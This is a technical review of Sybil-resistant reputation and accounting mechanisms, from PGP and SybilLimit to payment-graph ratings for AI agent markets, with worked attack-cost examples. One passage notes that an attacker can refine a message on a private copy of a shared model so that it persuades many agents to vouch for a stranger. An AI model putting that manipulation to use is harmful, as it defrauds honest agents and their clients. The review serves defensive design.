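Some networks use scores to decide who deserves help. On a file-sharing network, for example, members upload files for each other without payment, and members who only download become a burden. Seuken, Tang and Parkes (2010), in *Accounting Mechanisms for Distributed Work Systems*, distinguish accounting systems of this kind from reputation systems, which average opinions. An accounting system subtracts the work each member has received from the work it has done. If A reports that B worked for it, B's balance rises and A's falls.

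Fake identities, or Sybils, do more harm in an accounting system than in a search ranking. A website owner who uses Sybils to climb a search ranking cares only about the rank of the real site. In an accounting system, each Sybil with a positive balance can itself collect free work, and its owner can then discard it.

Seuken and colleagues first dealt with lying through their Drop-Edge rule, which ignores reports from anyone currently asking for work, so members can't improve their chances by exaggerating what they have done. A dishonest member can get around this by vouching for a Sybil that is asking for work while not asking for any itself.

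Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, then set out to prove that no reasonable accounting rule can prevent this. They assumed that:

- adding a member who has neither given nor received work changes nobody else's score;
- the rule treats other members alike whatever their names (they call this symmetry too, but each member may still have its own view of the rest);
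- one good report from a known member can be enough to get a stranger served;
- nobody gains by lying about work.

Suppose M has translated ten pages for service A, so A gives some weight to M's reports. If K, an honest stranger, does work for M and M reports it, A will translate a page for K. But M can also invent a stranger, known as a Sybil, and file the same report. A can't tell the Sybil from K, so it translates a page for the Sybil, which has done no work. Seuken and Parkes concluded that M could repeat this forever without doing any more work.

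Ten years later, Stannat and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, found a mistake in that conclusion, and report that Seuken and Parkes agreed with them. M had to translate ten pages before A would listen, and the proof did not subtract this work from what M gained by the attack. One free page from one Sybil is much less than M put in. M's gains are unlimited only if A would serve the fiftieth invented stranger as readily as the first, which the original assumptions did not guarantee.

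The Delft researchers made the impossibility result hold again by adding the missing assumption that the first stranger's score doesn't fall when M introduces a second. Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, had already published a version that counts the initial work against the attacker and assumes that A will serve any number of strangers whom M introduces. The corrected results rule out fewer defences than the original, because a designer can build a system in which the added assumption is false.

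For example, A can keep a balance for M and reduce it whenever A serves someone because M vouched for them. Seuken and Parkes proved that a rule like this stops unlimited attacks, although a Sybil can still get a little free work. The Delft paper gives a similar condition, under which all the strangers M introduces directly must share the score one of them would have received. Both remedies also penalise honest members who introduce many good newcomers.

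A stricter rule deducts the free work from M's own score, which removes the gain from the attack. But honest members also lose by introducing anyone, so they have a reason to keep quiet about good work. In credit networks, another design that Seuken and Parkes discuss, members vouch for people they already know and promise to pay if those people don't, so an attacker who vouches for their own Sybil is liable for its debts.

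Even a limit on the total score may not stop an attacker. Stannat and colleagues note that a personalised version of PageRank caps the score an attacker can accumulate, but the attacker can still obtain unlimited work by adding one Sybil and linking the two very heavily in both directions. The second row of the EigenTrust table has the same structure. M's score rose only to 17.1%, but that put M ahead of A and B, so a client that always picks the highest-rated of the three would give M every job.

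### Two networks that people used

Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP, released in 1991, made vouching part of ordinary software. To send someone a secret message, a user needs that person's public key, but an impostor could publish a key under the same name. PGP users therefore check that a key belongs to the person named on it and then sign it, creating a network of signatures called the web of trust.

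GnuPG, a widely used free version of PGP, accepts a key if the user has signed it personally. It also accepts a key signed by one person whose checking the user trusts fully, or by three whom the user trusts partly, as long as a chain of signatures no more than five steps long leads back to the user's own key. Each user decides privately whom to trust as a checker, so two users can disagree about the same key. Someone who signs a key vouches only for the owner's name, not for the owner's honesty or skill at a task such as translating Polish.

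Few people took part. Careful signing meant meeting in person, comparing long strings of characters and looking at passports. The software was also hard to use. In a 1999 study, Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve people 90 minutes with PGP, and only a third of them managed to sign and encrypt an email correctly. In 2011, Alexander Ulrich and colleagues found about 2.7 million keys on the public key servers, but only around 45,000 belonged to the largest group in which chains of signatures linked every key to every other.

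In 2014 two researchers, Richard Klafter and Eric Swanson, did something very close to what Cheng and Friedman's proof describes, using this group. For every key in it, they generated a fake with the same eight-character short identifier, and they had the fakes sign one another in the same pattern as the real keys. Somebody uploaded the fakes to the public servers in 2016. A program that traced signatures from its user's own key would have rejected them, since no genuine key had signed any of them. But a person who searched by short identifier and trusted a key because it had many signatures could easily have picked a fake.

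The key servers let anyone attach a signature to anyone's key, and nobody could delete it. In June 2019 attackers added roughly 150,000 junk signatures to each of the keys of two well-known PGP developers, and GnuPG could freeze when it tried to load them. GnuPG's maintainers then made the program ignore other people's signatures on keys from the servers by default, and a new server, keys.openpgp.org, did not distribute such signatures. These changes stopped the freezing but removed most of the web of trust from public view. ERC-8004 records are open to the same abuse, though the ledger fee makes flooding more expensive.

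Advogato, a website for free-software developers that Raph Levien started in 1999, used vouching to decide who could post. Members certified each other as apprentice, journeyer or master. For each level, the site calculated a flow of trust from a few accounts that Levien had chosen as seeds. Each account could handle a limited amount of flow, and this limit was large for the seeds and shrank with each step away from them. An account used one unit of flow to be accepted and could pass on the rest.

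This gives a limit that doesn't depend on how many fake accounts an attacker creates. Suppose a member with a capacity of 12 certifies an attacker by mistake. The member uses one unit, so at most 11 fake accounts can get in through that mistake, even if the attacker has created a million. If the attacker fools several members, the limit is the sum of their spare capacities. An attacker gains much more by fooling someone close to a seed than someone on the edge, and would gain the most by taking over a seed.

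### Few links between honest users and fakes

In SybilGuard, which Haifeng Yu and colleagues published in 2006, each user decides which other accounts to accept, starting from their own position in a social network rather than from a common set of seeds. The designers reasoned that an attacker can create any number of accounts and friendships between them, but has to deceive a real person to get a friendship with an honest user. They called friendships between the attacker's accounts and honest users attack edges, and assumed that there are few of them.

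The method uses long walks through the network. Each user fixes a random rule for passing walks along, so a walk arriving from a given friend always leaves by the same other friend. Two walks that cross the same friendship in the same direction therefore follow the same path from then on. A user accepts a stranger's account if the user's walks meet the account's walks often enough and the account has registered itself along its own path.

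In a well-connected network, the walks of two honest users will very probably meet. A Sybil's walk can enter the honest part of the network only across an attack edge, and all walks that cross the same edge then follow a single path. The path's length limits the number of places where accounts can register along it, and so limits the number of fakes each attack edge lets in. This limit grows in proportion to √n·log n, where n is the number of honest users. In the designers' simulation of a million-user network, the limit was nearly 2,000 fakes per attack edge.

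Two years later, Yu and colleagues replaced the single long walk with many short ones in SybilLimit. The limit on fakes per attack edge then grew only with log n, and it fell to around ten in the million-user simulation. They also proved that no method relying on the same assumptions could improve on this limit by more than a factor of log n.

Both results depend on a second assumption, that honest users form a single well-mixed network in which a short random walk has a fair chance of ending at any user. Yu and colleagues tested SybilLimit on three real social networks and found them suitable. Abedelaziz Mohaisen and colleagues measured a larger set of networks in 2010 and found that walks had to be much longer than designers had assumed. Longer walks let honest users find each other but also admit more fake identities.

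In the same year Bimal Viswanath and colleagues compared several of these defences, including SybilGuard and SybilLimit, and found that they all essentially ranked accounts by how closely they were tied to the community around a trusted starting point. A Sybil farm with few links to that community ranks low, but so does a group of honest people with few links, such as users in another country. The defences were less effective on networks with strong communities, and an attacker did better by befriending accounts close to the starting point than by making friends at random.

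The assumption about attack edges also fit real social networks poorly. In 2011, Zhi Yang and colleagues studied more than 600,000 fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network. Most had befriended ordinary users and had no links to other fakes, so they formed no separate region for an algorithm to cut off. The same year, Yazan Boshmaf and colleagues ran 102 automated accounts on Facebook for eight weeks and found that users who shared enough friends with a fake accepted up to 80% of its friend requests.

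In *Communities, Random Walks, and Social Sybil Defense*, Alvisi et al. give each user a list of accounts that the user can safely treat as genuine, instead of trying to classify every account. The amount of computation depends on the length of the list, not the size of the network. They acknowledge that the assumptions in their proofs still differ from conditions on real networks. Such a list is often good enough for a purchasing agent that needs a translator, because it needs only one reliable translator and can do without a hundred others that the list leaves out.

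### Can links between agents be scarce?

An agent can vouch for other agents thousands of times a day. If vouching is free and agents do it readily, there may be no useful limit on the number of attack edges.

Suppose honest agents vouch for any supplier that completes one job well, and a job costs the attacker five cents in computing. For $50 the attacker can do good jobs for 1,000 different clients, who will each vouch for it truthfully. At SybilLimit's rate of about ten fakes per link, those vouches would admit about 10,000 fakes, at half a cent each. The jobs could be even cheaper, since a typical x402 payment is a fraction of a cent. SybilLimit's proven limit would still hold, but it would do little to stop the attacker. Beyond a certain number of such links, relative to the number of honest members, the proof no longer applies.

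Agents' mistakes are also less independent than people's. On Advogato, a persuasive impostor was likely to fool some members and not others. If thousands of agents run on the same weights with similar instructions, a message that persuades one to vouch for a stranger will probably persuade many. The attacker can test the message in private on a copy of that model.

The honest part of the graph may also be a problem. Most agents on the Ethereum register had no client feedback in June, so a walk that started from a typical one would have no links to follow. Agents that serve one industry or platform may deal mainly with each other, so a defence like SybilGuard could reject them, as it would a farm, for having too few links to the rest of the graph. The graph should gain links as agents hire each other more often, but some of those links will be attackers'.

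Trust graphs can still be useful for agents. A company could start from suppliers it has paid for years, count all of an operator's agents as one member and allow only a short chain of introductions. Like PGP users who relied on meeting in person, it would be using links that took time and money to build, and it would face the same drawback that most newcomers have no such links. An open market with thousands of unfamiliar suppliers needs a link that honest agents can make quickly but that is expensive to make in bulk. A record of payment is an obvious candidate, as long as the attacker isn't paying itself.

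## Ratings computed from payment records

Suppose the owner of M, the dishonest translation service, buys a $100 translation from it through a second wallet. The ledger shows a $100 sale, but the owner still has the $100, minus any transaction fee. If the same wallet buys $100 of data from an unrelated company, the payment looks just as ordinary, but the owner no longer has the $100. A rating system can use that difference only if it takes into account where payments go as well as how many there are.

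### Why counting sales fails

The simplest way to rate sellers from a payment ledger is to count their sales, their customers or the money they took in. All three totals include payments that a seller arranged for itself.

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026. The researchers traced who funded the wallets and where the sellers' receipts went. In 21.2% of payments, a wallet paid itself or the money stayed within a closed group of linked wallets. Another 63.8% stayed within a linked group, but at least some money left that group. The remaining 15% reached someone outside any group the researchers could identify.

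Three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025. In another case, a funder started with $10,000 and sent money to 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to one recipient. The recipient received $415,765 and sent 98% of it back to the funder.

The 63.8% isn't necessarily fraud, since a company that holds wallets for its customers' agents can produce the same pattern. Regular timing and identical amounts don't prove fraud either, because honest agents also buy automatically at fixed prices. But in either case, a client who takes the totals as a count of independent customers will be badly misled.

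Even the ledger fee may not deter people from faking payments, because in x402 the intermediary that submits a payment usually covers it. Ling and colleagues estimate that intermediaries paid about $355,583 in fees for all 136.7 million payments, or about a quarter of a cent each.

One response is to combine usage with a measure of quality. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose AgentRank-UC, in which agents report how often they called another agent and how well the calls went. A program runs a calculation like EigenTrust's twice, once on the calls and once on their results, to get a usage score x and a competence score y for each agent. The final score is proportional to

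x^p × y^(1 − p)

where p, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of usage.

A simulation tested AgentRank-UC in a market of 100 agents, including a clique of five to ten mediocre Sybils that called each other heavily. The clique received 14% to 17% of the total score when agents were ranked by usage alone, 8% to 9% when they were ranked by competence alone, and 11% to 12% under AgentRank-UC, which combines the two. Including usage therefore gave the clique more influence than it had under competence alone.

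The simulated Sybils also reported results that reflected their real ability, although they called each other too often. A real farm would report that every job went perfectly. The proposal relies on signed reports, random audits and penalties to catch false reports, but the simulation didn't test these measures.

### Bazaar's limit on fraud

*Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011), an earlier design, used trade between strangers to limit how much a dishonest seller could steal. It was a response to cases such as that of an eBay user who opened 260 accounts, fabricated positive feedback and stole over $717,000 from more than 5,000 people.

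Bazaar links two users who have traded successfully and gives the link a capacity equal to the total value of their trades. Before a sale, it calculates the maximum flow between buyer and seller. If the flow is smaller than the price, Bazaar flags the sale, and the marketplace can block it or require escrow.

If the sale goes ahead, Bazaar holds capacity equal to the price along the paths it used. Good feedback releases the capacity and adds a new link between buyer and seller, worth the price of the sale. Neutral feedback, or none by a deadline, only releases the capacity, and bad feedback destroys it. Without the hold, a seller with a good record could take hundreds of orders before the first victim complained.

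A group of dishonest accounts can therefore steal no more than the capacity of its links to honest users, however many accounts it opens.

Post and colleagues tested Bazaar on 90 days of eBay UK records, with 8.9 million items of feedback in five categories. In simulation, it wrongly flagged between 1.1% and 4.7% of good sales, depending on the category. That test covered only users with at least five trades, so it gives little evidence about newcomers. The researchers also estimated that Bazaar would have flagged £164,792 worth of sales that ended in negative feedback, or 36% of the total. They calculated this by adding up how far each seller's bad sales exceeded its good ones. Some of the negative feedback may have come from buyers who were disappointed rather than defrauded.

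Because Bazaar's links work in both directions, a fraudster can buy $100 of goods from an honest seller, leave good feedback, and use the resulting link to steal $100 from someone else. If the goods are easy to resell, the link costs much less than $100.

### Anduin's three-step route

Bazaar decides whether a single sale is too risky, but a purchasing agent choosing among 400 translators needs to rank them. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) describes a way to do this. The paper comes from Circle Research. Circle issues USDC, the main currency of x402 payments, so it benefits if people find records of those payments useful.

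Anduin's graph has buyers on one side and providers on the other. A link joins a buyer to each provider it paid during a recent period, 90 days in the main tests, and in the simplest version the link's capacity is the amount paid. To rate a provider that the buyer has never used, the program looks for routes with three steps:

1. from the buyer to a provider it already pays;
2. from that provider to another of its customers;
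3. from that customer to the unfamiliar provider.

A route connects a buyer to a candidate when somebody who uses one of the buyer's suppliers also uses the candidate. Longer routes don't count. The paper gives three rules for turning these routes into a score.

The flow rule rates a candidate by the maximum flow from the buyer to that candidate. Customers who use the same supplier as the buyer share the capacity of the buyer's link to that supplier.

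The sum rule treats each of those customers separately, as if the buyer's whole capacity were available to each one. For a buyer b and a candidate q, it adds up over every such customer c:

min( Σ min(w(b, s), w(c, s)), w(c, q) )

Here w is the amount one party paid another, and the inner sum runs over the suppliers s that b and c share. A customer's contribution is limited by its overlap with the buyer and by what it paid the candidate.

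The amplified rule computes a maximum flow with increased capacity on the buyer's links to suppliers. If three customers of a supplier have also paid the candidate, the program triples the capacity of the buyer's link to that supplier. The customers can divide the extra capacity unevenly.

Under the flow rule, a candidate's score can't exceed the total the buyer has paid its suppliers. All flow to the candidate starts at the buyer and leaves through the buyer's links to those suppliers, and each link carries at most what the buyer paid that supplier. An attacker can't raise these limits, because only the buyer can spend from the buyer's wallet.

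Under all three rules, a provider whose only customers are fakes also can't score more than the farm paid the buyer's suppliers. Every route to that provider runs through the farm's wallets, and those payments are the only links from the suppliers to the wallets. The proof also assumes that the attacker controls none of the buyer's suppliers.

### An example with a Sybil farm

Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing agent has paid $30 to D, a dictionary service, and $10 to T, which sells tariff data. The agent has not yet hired a translator and is comparing A, an honest service, with M.

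Two other customers have used A. One, a bookseller's agent, paid D $50 and A $60. The other, a shipping company's agent, paid D $10, T $15 and A $20.

Under the flow rule, $30 can pass through D and the bookseller, and $10 through T and the shipping company, so A scores $40, the most the purchasing agent can give anyone. Under the sum rule, the bookseller contributes $30 and the shipping company $20, so A scores $50. Under the amplified rule, the purchasing agent's link to D increases to $60 because two of D's customers have paid A. The bookseller can now carry $50 and the shipping company $20, so A scores $70.

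M's operator creates 1,000 fake customers. Each pays M $1,000, with the operator reusing the same money for every payment. M still scores zero under all three rules, because none of the fake customers has paid D or T. The operator then has each one buy one cent's worth of data from D, which costs $10 in all.

| Rule | A's score | M's score | Least the operator must spend to pass A |
|---|---|---|---|
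| Number of customers | 2 | 1,000 | Three fees |
| Number of customers who share a supplier with the buyer | 2 | 1,000 | Three cents and six fees |
| Total those customers paid the candidate | $80 | $1,000,000 | One cent and two fees |
| Flow | $40 | $10 | Impossible; $40 plus fees buys a tie |
| Sum | $50 | $10 | Just over $50, plus fees |
| Amplified | $70 | $10 | Just over $70, plus fees |

If the operator used 10,000 fakes but still spent only $10 at D, M's score would stay at $10.

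The flow rule's ceiling also makes it a poor way to choose a translator. Every honest translator with enough well-connected customers will reach $40, and the purchasing agent will have to choose among them at random. The other two rules have no ceiling, which lets the agent distinguish between good candidates but also lets an attacker willing to pay enough reach first place.

### How well it predicted, and what an attack would cost

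Ramji and colleagues collected 66 million x402 payments from 157 days between March and August 2026. The payments came from 162,882 buyers and totalled $6.1 million, and the median payment was one cent. The researchers calculated ratings as of 21 June and then checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the following 30 days.

Few buyers qualified for the test. Of the 136,646 who had paid anyone in the previous 90 days, 3,656 paid again in the next 30, and 813 of those paid a provider that was new to them and already had at least two customers. The program had to identify this provider from an average of 381 candidates.

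The amplified rule ranked the right provider first for 23.6% of the 813 buyers, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers. This was its best result with the paper's main ways of weighting payments, and it came from using the logarithm of the amount paid. To calculate attack costs, the researchers weighted payments by dollars plus fees, which gives the figures for the last three rules in this table.

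| Rule | Next provider ranked first | Cost of first place with all 813 buyers | Cost of a top-25 place with all 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of customers who share a supplier | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Total those customers paid | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

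The second row is collaborative filtering, the "customers who bought this also bought" method. It predicts about as well as the amplified rule, so Anduin's advantage is almost entirely that it is more expensive to attack. The 813 buyers had spent $41,331 in total. To rank first for all of them, an attacker would have to spend 20% of that sum under the amplified rule and 0.9% under collaborative filtering.

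The flow rule has the strongest guarantee, but it predicted little better than counting customers because 78% of buyers had several candidates tied.

The 20% is an average, and the figure for the largest buyer was much lower. That buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could take first place with it for $291, or 2.3% of that amount. An attacker would sensibly ignore the 734 smallest buyers, because they had spent only $3,765 in total and adding them to an attack on the 79 largest would cost another $2,769.

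The $217,539 cost of taking first place in a ranking by number of customers consists of 12.8 million fees at an assumed $0.017 each. At the quarter of a cent that Ling and colleagues found on Base, the total would be about $33,000, and the attacker would pay none of it if an intermediary covered the fees.

All these attacks were simulated. The researchers inserted a fake provider into the records and calculated the cheapest payments that would raise it to a given rank. The calculation doesn't cover an attacker who does some honest work first, or one who steals an established customer's wallet and so gets its payment history for free.

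A more basic problem is that the prediction test may have counted wallets under common control as separate buyers. Ramji and colleagues removed payments from a wallet to itself, but they don't mention removing groups of wallets run by one operator. If one operator runs 300 wallets from the same script, the wallets will share suppliers and switch to the same new provider, which makes the switch easy to predict. Much of the traffic on Base stayed inside linked groups, so some of the 813 "buyers" could be wallets of this kind. The paper doesn't show how the rules perform without them.

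The paper also understates the number of voluntary ratings. It dismisses them partly on the grounds that there are fewer than 4,000, citing Xiong and colleagues, who counted 155,300 on three blockchains and 3,058 on Ethereum alone.

### AgentValve limits the payment

A client who can't tell whether a seller is honest can still decide how much to risk. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026) adapts Bazaar's holds to a market without a central operator. A smart contract refuses any payment that the client's trust links can't support.

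The designers first choose some trusted agents and give them links with a fixed capacity in dollars. When a client wants to pay a seller, a program outside the blockchain looks for paths with enough spare capacity. The contract checks the paths, sends the money and reserves the capacity in one step, so two clients can't rely on the same capacity at once. The client's feedback then releases or destroys the capacity, as in Bazaar.

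Suppose the links from honest agents to M and all its fakes have a total capacity of $40. Honest clients can then have at most $40 at risk with the whole group at any moment. If M cheats one client out of $40 and the client complains, that capacity disappears, and no honest client can pay M through the system until M earns or buys more.

AgentValve fixes the weakness in Bazaar by giving links a direction, so M gains nothing as a seller by buying from honest agents. M needs an honest client to pay it and report that the work was good, or it can pay a non-refundable fee for starting capacity equal to the fee.

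In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed at the limit. Under two comparison policies, one based on the number of good reports and the other on their value, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of fakes. The researchers had designed those policies to produce this growth, so the test mainly confirms that the software follows the proof.

The difficulty is that honest payments can be blocked. Zhang and colleagues built a trust graph of 1,055 participants from Ethereum records and tried 100 payments. No set of paths had enough capacity for 44 of them. The contract admitted 13 payments when each could use only one path of at most two links, and 50 when each could use up to eight paths of at most ten links. On a larger and denser artificial graph, the contract admitted every payment under the looser limits.

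Longer paths also help a different attacker, a buyer who pays honest sellers and then complains falsely to destroy other agents' capacity. If a path can have H links, this buyer can destroy up to H − 1 dollars of capacity between honest agents for each dollar it has paid them. A market with few links is more exposed to this sabotage because it needs long paths to work at all.

Admitting a simple payment costs between $0.04 and $0.21 on Ethereum, excluding the feedback fee. That is reasonable for a $500 contract, but it is at least four times the median payment in the Anduin data.

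The limit also applies only to losses at any one time, so total losses over a year could be much larger. If M delivers a $40 translation with errors that the client never notices, M's capacity returns once the deadline passes, and M can do it again. If the client is pleased, M's capacity rises to $80.

### What a payment doesn't show

A payment record shows only that money moved. In Anduin, a customer who paid for a useless translation raises the seller's score just as a satisfied customer does, so successful fraud improves the fraudster's rating. Anduin's prediction test can't detect this because it checks whom buyers paid next, not whether they were satisfied.

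Repeat business is better evidence, but 51% of the buyer–provider pairs in the data had only one payment between them. When Ramji and colleagues counted the days on which a buyer had paid a provider, the amplified rule's success rate rose to 25.5%. Faking such a record takes time as well as money, though an attacker can prepare many fakes during the same month. Bazaar and AgentValve use the buyer's verdict instead, which brings back the problem of buyers who don't report or can't judge.

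An attacker also doesn't entirely lose the money it spends with honest suppliers. M's operator gets real data from D, which it may have needed anyway or may be able to resell. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with refunds in their system, because a payment can be returned while the capacity it created remains.

A buyer with no history has no suppliers, so Anduin can't rate anyone for it. The paper suggests starting from a list of approved providers. A new provider stays unrated until somebody with a connection to the buyer tries it. Bazaar lets newcomers borrow links from friends or leave a refundable deposit. Even experienced buyers may have few payment links to follow. Ling and colleagues found that the typical pair among the 40 largest recipients on Base had no payers in common.

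The most serious weakness is the assumption that the buyer's existing suppliers are honest. If D secretly belongs to M's operator, the fakes' payments to D return to that operator, so they cost only fees. Under the flow rule, M still can't gain more than $30 through D, because the purchasing agent paid D only $30. Under the sum and amplified rules, each fake that pays $30 to D and $30 to M adds another $30 to M's score. A hundred fakes would bring it to $3,000, for 200 fees, or $3.40 at the paper's assumed rate. The sum and amplified rules, which predicted well, therefore lose their protection once a single supplier is dishonest, and an attacker can become a supplier by selling the buyer something useful at a good price.

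## Abandoning a bad record and starting again

When enough customers have complained about M, its operator can register a new service, N, and run the same software under that name. N starts with no reports, good or bad. Whether this whitewashing benefits the operator depends on how the market treats a service with no record.

The registry formula from the first translation example gives every newcomer 50%. If M has two good reports out of ten, it scores 3/12, or 25%, so its operator can double the score by starting again. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) shows that a designer can easily make this worse. In its simulated community of researchers, a careless way of filling in missing data put an inactive newcomer at the 89th percentile, above a strong, established researcher at the 75th. A corrected version raised the strong researcher to about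 the 90th percentile, but 23% of honest accounts would still have ranked higher under a fresh identity. The paper concludes that no method of combining scores can deter people from abandoning a bad record, and that deterrence depends on how a system admits newcomers.

### Why newcomers pay dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how much cooperation a market can sustain if anyone can change names freely. One of their examples is a woman who pretended to have an eating disorder in an online support group. When the members found out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then to others. In another case, a girl deceived a group for parents of premature babies. The group began checking that new members really were parents, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

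Friedman and Resnick's model is a game that repeats indefinitely. In each round, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point; if both cheat, neither gets any. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but a player who changes names looks exactly like a newcomer.

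If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who broke this rule in the previous round. This fails when names are free, because a cheat can take the extra point and come back as a newcomer, with whom everyone cooperates. In theory the players could prevent this by all agreeing to stop cooperating forever after a single offence, but then one mistake or one vandal would destroy the market. Stopping for only a few rounds doesn't help much, because in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every round, so the punishment would never end.

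The arrangement that survives is one in which newcomers pay dues. Veterans sometimes cheat newcomers, and newcomers have to cooperate anyway. A name with a good history is then worth something, and its owner loses that value by dropping it. In a large market where mistakes are rare, veterans must cheat the newcomers they meet with probability

q = 1 / [(1 − α)(2 − α)]

If a tenth of the players leave each round, q is about 58%. A veteran who cheats another veteran gains 1 point. The cheater has a 90% chance of still being in the game next round, and would then expect 1.11 points less as a newcomer than as a veteran. The expected loss is therefore 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1 point, which cancels the gain.

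Dues are wasteful because a newcomer who gets cheated ends up 2 points worse off, while the veteran gains only 1. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average player stays ten rounds and earns 9.47 points instead of 10, a loss of about 5%. If a fifth leave, the loss is 11%.

Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does much better than one in which veterans take from newcomers. (In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone.) Veterans must expect to earn enough more than newcomers that nobody profits from cheating and re-entering under a new identity. Taking from newcomers is the least wasteful way to create that gap, because somebody receives part of what they lose. Making newcomers spend their first months on tiny jobs wastes more, because their lost earnings go to no one. Sparing newcomers after rounds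 in which nobody cheated would help little, because a large market has hardly any such rounds.

Real markets impose dues on newcomers in various ways. Some eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and among traders of *Magic* cards, the person without a reputation had to send their card first. A purchasing agent could likewise ask N to deliver the translation before being paid. But dues for AI agents need to cost money, because an agent can get through a hundred small jobs overnight, and dues that rely on a newcomer's patience may be much lighter for N than for a human translator.

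### An entry fee or a single name

The simplest way to charge money is to collect an entry fee for each name. If the market divides the fees equally among its players, an honest player who stays for an average time gets the fee back, and nothing is wasted. However, a player who leaves early doesn't get the full fee back, and the payments give other players a reason to stay after they have lost interest.

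The market could keep the fees or give them to charity, but a fee that deters a rich cheat may exclude a poor honest player. Friedman and Resnick consider a case where money matters a hundred times less to some players than to others. If a tenth of the players leave each round, a fee large enough to deter the rich players would cost a poor player the equivalent of 111 points, when a lifetime of play is worth 10. In an agent market, a fee that deters a well-funded fraudster might shut out a student with one translation agent.

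Friedman and Resnick's other remedy is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks who each applicant is and issues only one identifier per person for each market. It doesn't need to know which identifier belongs to whom. They compare the method to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant writes a new name on a letter, seals it inside and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person has not already applied for that market and signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter. The applicant now has a certified name that the intermediary has never seen. Cryptographers call the digital version a blind signature.

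In the model, having an intermediary issue each person only one name restores almost full cooperation. Players may still use ordinary names, but everyone treats players who do as cheats, so no one has a reason to. The model leaves out some practical problems. Somebody has to confirm that the applicants are different people, and everyone has to trust that the intermediary isn't issuing extra names to its friends. An intermediary that watches the market can also guess that a new name belongs to whoever applied just before it appeared, unless applicants wait a while before using their names. People whose records are damaged by false reports can't start again either.

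### A good record as bait

A cheat in Friedman and Resnick's game gains 1 point whether their record is long or short. In a real market, a service with a better record gets larger orders and holds more of its customers' money, so it can steal more. Gatta and colleagues included this effect in their model of agent markets.

Suppose clients prepay M for translations. In one period, M's operator can do the work honestly, or can take the money and start again. The choice depends on six quantities:

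- v is the value of the business that clients entrust to M in the period, which grows with both the level and the maturity of its reputation;
- θ is the share of v that the operator can steal;
- f is the share of v that M earns as a fee if it is honest;
- s is the stake, as a share of v, that the operator forfeits for cheating;
- a is what it costs to tie up each dollar of stake for the period, such as lost interest;
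- k is the fixed cost of getting back into business afterwards.

Cheating brings in (θ − s)v − k. Honest work brings in fv − asv, before the cost of doing it well. Subtracting one from the other shows that cheating pays more at once if

[θ − f − s(1 − a)]v − k > 0

Let θ = 0.5, f = 0.05, a = 0.02 and k = $10. With no stake, the bracket is 0.45 and cheating is profitable once M holds more than about $22 of business. With a 40% stake, the bracket is 0.058 and the threshold is about $172. With a 46% stake, the bracket is negative, so cheating is unprofitable at any volume. These thresholds are somewhat too high because they leave out the cost of doing good work, which a thief avoids.

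They also assume that the thief always loses the stake, but that depends on the procedure for deciding who cheated. If customers can prove only half of all frauds, the 40% stake costs a thief 20% on average, and the threshold drops from $172 to about $39.

### How future earnings change the answer

An operator who steals also gives up future fees. Let β be the value today of a dollar that M would earn next period. β is close to 1 if customers arrive often and the operator plans to stay in business, and close to 0 if the operator is about to leave.

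Gatta and colleagues' results are clearest for reputations that change very slowly. In the limiting case, an honest service keeps its present volume of business forever, and its future is worth (f − as)v / (1 − β). The table shows their formulas applied to the example, assuming that a new identity attracts no business.

| Value today of a dollar next period (β) | Cheating pays above this volume, no stake | Cheating pays above this volume, 40% stake |
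|---|---|---|
| $0 | $22 | $172 |
| $0.50 | $25 | $625 |
| $0.80 | $40 | Never |
| $0.95 | Never | Never |

In the last row, every dollar of business M attracts will bring in fees worth a dollar today, while a thief could take only 50 cents of it. When β is 0.80, the future fees are worth only 25 cents. Without a stake, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting if

θ > f / (1 − β)

and less tempting if θ is smaller. So a high rating can be a reason for caution when margins are thin, theft is easy and the operator may soon leave. A client would be unwise to give the top-rated translator a prepaid order far larger than any it has handled before.

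The limiting case exaggerates the punishment, because a real newcomer can rebuild its reputation. Gatta and colleagues also solved the full problem by computer, with θ = 0.7 and f = 0.06, for every combination of 300 reputation levels and 300 maturity levels. They measured the share of combinations in which cheating was the best choice. Larger stakes and a higher β generally reduced this share. In one set of runs with β = 0.9 and slow-moving reputations, cheating became more tempting as reputation grew. Raising the stake reversed this and eventually left no combination in which cheating was best. When reputations changed faster, the simple rule above no longer held for every combination.

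The runs also compared letting a cheat keep its name with a lower score and making it start again from almost nothing. Cheating was generally the best choice in fewer cases when the cheat had to start again. Averaging reports lowers a score too little to deter theft. If M has 1,000 good reports and no bad ones, one report of outright theft moves its score under the registry formula from 99.9% to 99.8%. A registry that wants to deter theft should cancel the whole record once someone proves a theft.

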